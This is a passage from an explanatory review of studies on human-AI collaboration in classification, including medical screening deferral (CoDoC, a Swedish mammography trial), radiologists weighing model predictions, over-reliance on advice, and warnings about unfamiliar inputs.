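A hospital usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software it buys, so it cannot use Mozannar and Sontag's method. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which is designed to be added to existing software. CoDoC learns from past cases, using only the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, and never processes the image.

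For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether the software or the clinician is more likely to be right. It typically accepts the software's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician for scores in between. Because few screened patients have the disease, many cut-offs can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few cases do not determine the cut-offs.

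The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Normal double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
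| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Deferring to double reading gave slightly better results than double reading alone and cut the readers' workload by about two thirds. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that false positives fell by 25%, although the rounded figures in the table imply about 20%.

When the system deferred to the first reader, a person had to read only about 15% of the mammograms. This version produced about 100 fewer false alarms than double reading but detected about 13 fewer cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but that depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error.

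In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, the team showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. Clinicians may still have been right on many images that these two systems got wrong, but the confidence scores did not distinguish those images from the rest.

All the results come from historical records. For the English mammograms and one of the two American collections, the team tuned CoDoC on cases from the same source as the test cases, so those results do not show whether CoDoC, once tuned, would work at a new hospital. The clinicians had read the images as part of their normal work. A radiologist who received only the deferred cases would see a higher proportion of cancers and difficult images, and might judge them differently.

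### Testing whether a person adds information

A person can be less accurate than a model and still have information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such information. In its medical example, physicians appeared to add information even though a screening tool was arguably more accurate.

The method uses cases that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose there are 100 pairs of X-rays. In each pair, one patient is ill and the other healthy, the model gives both X-rays the same score, and a doctor has called exactly one of the patients ill. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the score, swapping the two answers should make no difference on average, so the doctor should be right on about 50 pairs. If the doctor is right on 65, luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone guessing would do at least that well only about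 0.2% of the time.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a way to combine human and model predictions. They group inputs that a class of models cannot distinguish, find the groups in which human judgement adds information, and use it only in those groups. They report that these groups can be identified in advance, even when the models are more accurate than people on average.

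Two photographs with the same score usually have different pixels, so a person who does better than the model may have seen something in the picture that the model missed. Only a test that held the whole picture fixed could show that the person used information from outside it. The groups also come from past data, so they may not fit pictures from a new place.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

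Calculating the best combination requires cases with known answers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what people can do when they know how their own forecasts relate to the truth, and to the model's forecasts, but are unsure how the model's forecasts relate to the truth. For numerical forecasts, a simple way of adding the model's forecast to the person's is guaranteed to help if and only if

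γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is due to error. If δ is 0.4 and v is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2. The errors must overlap less when the person is a better forecaster, so with the same δ and a v of 0.1, γ must be below 0.04.

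Their data are forecasts of events and survey experiment results, not images. People's errors correlated with GPT-5's at 0.96 on the events, and with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini at 0.22 on the experiments. The correlation was negative in only one of twelve combinations of instructions and tasks.

The relation between human and model forecasts also varied by topic. Byun and Wilder used all topics but one to fit a formula for combining the two, then applied it to the remaining topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to the topic itself. For experiments on gender norms, it did slightly better than the formula fitted to that topic. They found no reliable way to predict which topics would produce large errors.

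The size of this effect may be quite different for images. Xu and colleagues found that different types of network made the most human-like errors under mild and severe distortions, so a correlation measured on one kind of picture may not hold for another.

### People who have seen the model's answer

In these calculations, the person's answer does not depend on the model's, but in practice people often see the model's answer first and change their own. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) measured this effect in earlier experiments on judging reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Compared with people working alone, those who saw the AI's answer were 6 to 25 points more accurate when it was right, depending on the task, and less accurate on all 23 questions that it got wrong.

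Across three tasks, people working with the AI achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the gain that perfect allocation would have produced. If the same shares applied to the 1,000 pictures, where the possible gain is four points, the combined accuracy would be about 90.8% to 91.5%, compared with 94% under perfect allocation. The 40 pictures that only the person gets right would be at particular risk, because the person would see a wrong answer from the model each time.

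## Trials in which people work with a model's advice

In a trial, people see the model's answer while they decide, so the result includes cases where wrong advice leads them to abandon a right answer. Researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without the advice, so that a difference in accuracy comes from the advice and not from who received it.

Whether people improve on the model depends on two rates. Let a be the model's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that people keep, and c the share of its wrong answers that they replace with right ones. Then

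joint accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose people keep 98% of the model's right answers. If the model is 95% accurate, they must correct more than 38% of its errors to do better than the model alone. If unfamiliar images lower its accuracy to 70%, correcting 5% of its errors is enough.

People therefore seem to be most useful on unfamiliar pictures, but k and c can change along with the pictures. Someone who doesn't notice the change may go on accepting the model's advice (over-reliance), and someone who loses faith in the model may reject its right answers too (under-reliance). Only a trial can measure these problems, and trials usually end with the person's judgement, so they would not cover what went wrong at Kenwood High School after the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

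### Unfamiliar cases in tables and text

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran randomised experiments with familiar and unfamiliar cases on three tasks, none of which used images. In two tasks, online workers read a few facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests. They predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether the defendant would reoffend within two years in the other. In the third task, workers read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

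To create a shift, the team trained a simple linear model only on defendants over a certain age (25 or 26) or on longer biographies. The unfamiliar cases were younger defendants and shorter biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table compares people working without help to the model alone. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks.

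| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no group beat the model by a statistically significant margin. Some groups were slightly more accurate than the model on the defendants, but every group was clearly less accurate on the biographies.

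Most of the narrowing probably came from the model's decline, because the same narrowing appears in the table, where people had no advice. Liu and colleagues' study of pretrial release offers weak evidence that people can spot bad advice. People's judgements matched the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendants were unfamiliar, but this was also true of people who never saw the predictions.

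Some participants got interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and watch how the prediction changed. They were no more accurate than people who saw fixed highlights, and no less likely to accept wrong predictions, although in the two defendant tasks more of them said the help was useful. In the pretrial task, people who used the interactive tools were more likely to name age as important to their decisions and less likely to name earlier convictions, which were a better guide. The team suspects that the tools reinforced biases people already had.

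Chiang and Yin (2021) reported a more worrying pattern. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the model more when the data were unfamiliar to it, and it was less accurate on such data. The biography results are weak evidence of the same pattern. People tended to agree with the model slightly more on the short, unfamiliar biographies, perhaps because a short text left them unsure of their own answer.

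If people rely on advice when their own judgement is weak, they will be more likely to accept a model's mistakes on images they find hard themselves, and an image being unfamiliar to the model won't make them more careful. A reviewer should therefore probably catch the mistake when a model misclassifies a cow on a beach, but would be much less likely to catch it with a bobcat half hidden in an infrared picture. This is a guess, because the experiments it is based on used material other than photographs.

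In another text task, moderating online comments, Lai and colleagues had 240 online workers write keyword rules for when to trust a model's verdict that a comment was toxic, rather than judge comments one at a time. The rules made the model's verdicts more precise. When the model was trained on comments from the same source, the combination beat both the model alone and the keyword rules alone. When it was trained on other comments, the combination beat the model alone but did worse than the keyword rules alone. With rules like these, nobody has to spot a wrong verdict as it appears. The same is true of a rule that people check a camera's pictures after heavy snow.

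### Advice about pictures

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults tasks such as judging the size of a crowd and telling look-alike animals apart. People trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right. These errors matter most for anyone hoping that people will correct a classifier's mistakes, because the person could have given the right answer without the advice.

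In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 noisy photographs into 16 everyday classes, with a classifier's help on 192 of them. A third of the people worked with a classifier less accurate than they were, a third with one about as accurate, and a third with a more accurate one. The help improved accuracy in all three groups. People with the weakest classifier did better than either they or it could do alone, so they can't have been simply copying its answers.

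People also came close to the accuracy of perfect allocation, though they could have exceeded it. The display shaded all 16 classes by the probability the classifier gave them, so a person could pick the classifier's second choice and correctly label an image that both would have got wrong separately.

Several features of the experiment made it easier for participants to use the advice well. They had to pass a short test on noisy pictures, they rated their confidence each time, and they learned the right answer after every picture. People checking wildlife cameras or security alerts rarely get that feedback. The classifiers had also trained on the same kind of noise, so the pictures were hard but not unfamiliar. Participants had 192 chances to learn when the classifier was reliable, and this pattern did not change during the experiment.

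### Explanations by matching image regions

A person might reject more bad advice if they could see what it was based on. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), built classifiers that compare a new picture with the training pictures. The simplest, kNN, chooses the most common label among the 20 most similar training pictures. Two others, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, start with the 50 most similar and re-rank them by how well five small regions match. Users saw up to five of the training pictures behind the answer, with boxes around the matching regions for EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr.

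Nguyen and colleagues showed about 700 online workers pictures from ImageNet or from a set of 200 bird species, along with the classifier's suggested label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. They calculated team accuracy by accepting the classifier's confident answers automatically and using people's judgements for the rest.

| Classifier | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, team | Birds, alone | Birds, team |
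|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 86.11% | 88.63% | 87.38% | 87.45% |
| kNN | 85.95% | 87.24% | 87.40% | 86.66% |
| EMD-Corr | 85.91% | 88.02% | 86.88% | 86.86% |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36% | 87.89% | 85.48% | 86.25% |

People improved accuracy by about two points on ImageNet and almost not at all on birds, which most of them presumably could not identify. On both sets, the best team used ResNet-50 without explanations. People working with CHM-Corr did worse on birds than ResNet-50 did alone. The gains may also overstate the teams' performance, because people only accepted or rejected a label, and a correctly rejected image still needs the right label.

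The explanations did change what people accepted. CHM-Corr's users rejected 53% of its wrong bird labels, compared with 41% for ResNet-50's users, but they accepted only 86% of its right ones, compared with 90%. In that part of the study half of the labels were wrong, which favours anything that makes people more suspicious. If 13% of labels were wrong, as is roughly true of these classifiers on birds, the same rates would make CHM-Corr's users right 81.8% of the time and ResNet-50's users 83.5%. The explanation would pay off only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 24% of pictures. (The two groups judged different classifiers' answers, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.)

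Classifiers easily reach that error rate on shifted pictures. ResNet-50 was wrong on 64% of ImageNet-R's artworks and other renditions and on 76% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. Matching regions raised accuracy there by only one or two points, so a person would still have had many errors to correct. But Nguyen and colleagues tested people working with classifiers only on ordinary pictures, and people might accept and reject labels at quite different rates for sketches.

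### Radiologists with and without patient histories

In these experiments, people and the classifier saw the same picture and little else. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested what happens when people also have information that isn't in the picture. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Each worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and a model's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model had received.

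In part of the study, the same radiologist diagnosed the same patient under every experimental condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that memory of the case would fade. The team scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

The history improved the diagnoses. The model's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and their estimates moved towards its predictions. The predictions improved diagnoses when the model was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also made uncertain radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

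Extra information cannot make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the model's predictions with their own evidence wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists made two mistakes: they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of that evidence. The second mistake can make a diagnosis worse, whereas the team proves that the first alone could only lose some of the benefit.

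An invented case shows how. Suppose that 10% of a certain group of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that makes pneumonia six times as likely, and the patient's fever and blood results make it three times as likely again:

1/9 × 6 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%

The model now reports that its own reading of the X-ray makes pneumonia six times as likely. If it has picked up the same shadow and nothing more, the right answer is still 67%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies by six again:

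1/9 × 6 × 3 × 6 = 12, a probability of 92%

The radiologist should give the patient's history full weight, because the model was not given it. They should discount the model's prediction only to the extent that it repeats what they have already seen in the X-ray. But a probability alone does not show which parts of the X-ray it was based on. Having information the model lacked therefore improves a person's own judgement, but does not help them decide how far to trust the model's prediction.

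The team also calculated that most patients should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who sees the predictions.

The model dates from 2019, and a better one would strengthen the case for letting it handle some patients without a radiologist. The experiment did not compare familiar hospitals with unfamiliar ones. Confident predictions helped these radiologists, but they could become harmful if the model stays confident when it is wrong, as models relying on a shortcut often do.

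### The average over many experiments

The radiologists' result is fairly typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and expressed the difference as

g = (combination's average − better one's average) / standard deviation

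The average g was −0.23. If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 points, people working with AI would score 2.3 points below the better of the two working alone. People with AI did better on average than people alone, so the advice usually helped those who had to make the decision anyway.

People and AI together did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI (average g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (average g = −0.54). People who are better at a task may also be better at judging which answers to reject, and a person who is worse than the model has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

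This gives some reason to expect people to help once distribution shift has made a model less accurate than they are. The evidence is indirect because the experiments differed in many ways besides whether people or the AI performed better. Also, people working with an AI that was reliable until recently have learned to trust it, unlike people who outperformed the AI from the start.

The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations. If people and AI are both truly 80% accurate, a small experiment might measure them at 78% and 82%, and the combination then has to beat 82%. This bias cannot explain why combinations came out ahead when people were more accurate than the AI. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. Models have improved since then, so there are presumably now more tasks where the combination does worse than the AI alone.

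### Breast screening in Sweden

A large medical trial had a much better outcome. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the radiologists could see the software's assessment.

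Screening with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. In the interim results, using the software reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The total behind these percentages includes only cancers that came to light, either at screening or before the next screening. The second group, called interval cancers, was 12% less common with the software, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For every 100 interval cancers after standard screening, there were about 88 after screening with the software. Given the two percentages, this implies that standard screening found about 282 cancers and screening with the software found about 363. Roughly 80 more women had a cancer found at screening, but only 12 fewer had one diagnosed before the next screening. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble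 before the next screening, and the benefit to those women is less certain.

The trial does not contradict the average of the 106 experiments, because it compared radiologists working with software to two radiologists working without it. No group had the software decide alone, so the trial cannot show whether the combination did better than the software. The software also both allocated the radiologists' attention and advised them, and the trial did not separate the two effects. Allocating attention avoids much of the difficulty that Agarwal and colleagues found, because a score can bring in a second reader without a radiologist having to weigh it correctly.

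The trial also did not test the effect of shift. Both groups came from the same screening programme, and the researchers did not compare mammograms that resembled the software's training data with mammograms that did not. If a clinic's machines produced unfamiliar images, the scores might be too low. Only one radiologist would then read the mammogram of a woman with cancer, and that radiologist would see a reassuring score. A clinic could detect some such failures without knowing any diagnoses by tracking how many examinations score 10, but this would not reveal a fault that gave high scores to the wrong women.

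### Telling people that a case is unfamiliar

If people do not notice unfamiliar cases, a system could point them out. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, tested this with numerical predictions made from a list of features, not with images. People could adjust an algorithm's prediction, and ideally they would have adjusted it more when the case was unlike the training data. Those who saw both usual and unusual cases adjusted the two kinds too similarly. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only one kind.

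Telling people when a case was unusual reduced this error by 35%, telling them when a case was usual reduced it by 28%, and giving both kinds of message reduced it by 49%. If a 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, people who got both kinds of message would still be 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

The messages relied on a simple check of whether a feature, such as a person's age, was outside the range in the training data. No such check exists for photographs, and the closest detectors often label an unusual picture of a known class as an unknown class, so their warnings would be less accurate than those in the experiment.

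One early study, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), did test warnings of this kind on images, along with other health data such as recordings of movement. People saw a score for how closely each input resembled the model's training data, and they found the model more trustworthy when the score was shown. They were more willing to make a medical decision after a positive result if the score was high, and less willing if it was low. They also learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and did so best with images.

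These changes in behaviour are promising, but people who are willing to act can still be wrong. For example, someone who distrusts the model's answer on every low-scoring picture would reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

A recent fact-checking experiment suggests that warnings may be needed most when a model reports high confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, even though they gave its predictions too little weight overall. A reviewer who behaved this way with images would look least carefully when a shortcut had made the classifier confidently wrong.

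Asking reviewers to try harder may not be enough. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses assessing patients did not reliably recognise when AI predictions were right or wrong. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses had not reduced their effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI. Seeing the prediction appeared to change how they thought about the patient. If reviewers recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, there would at least be evidence of whether the model had changed their thinking.
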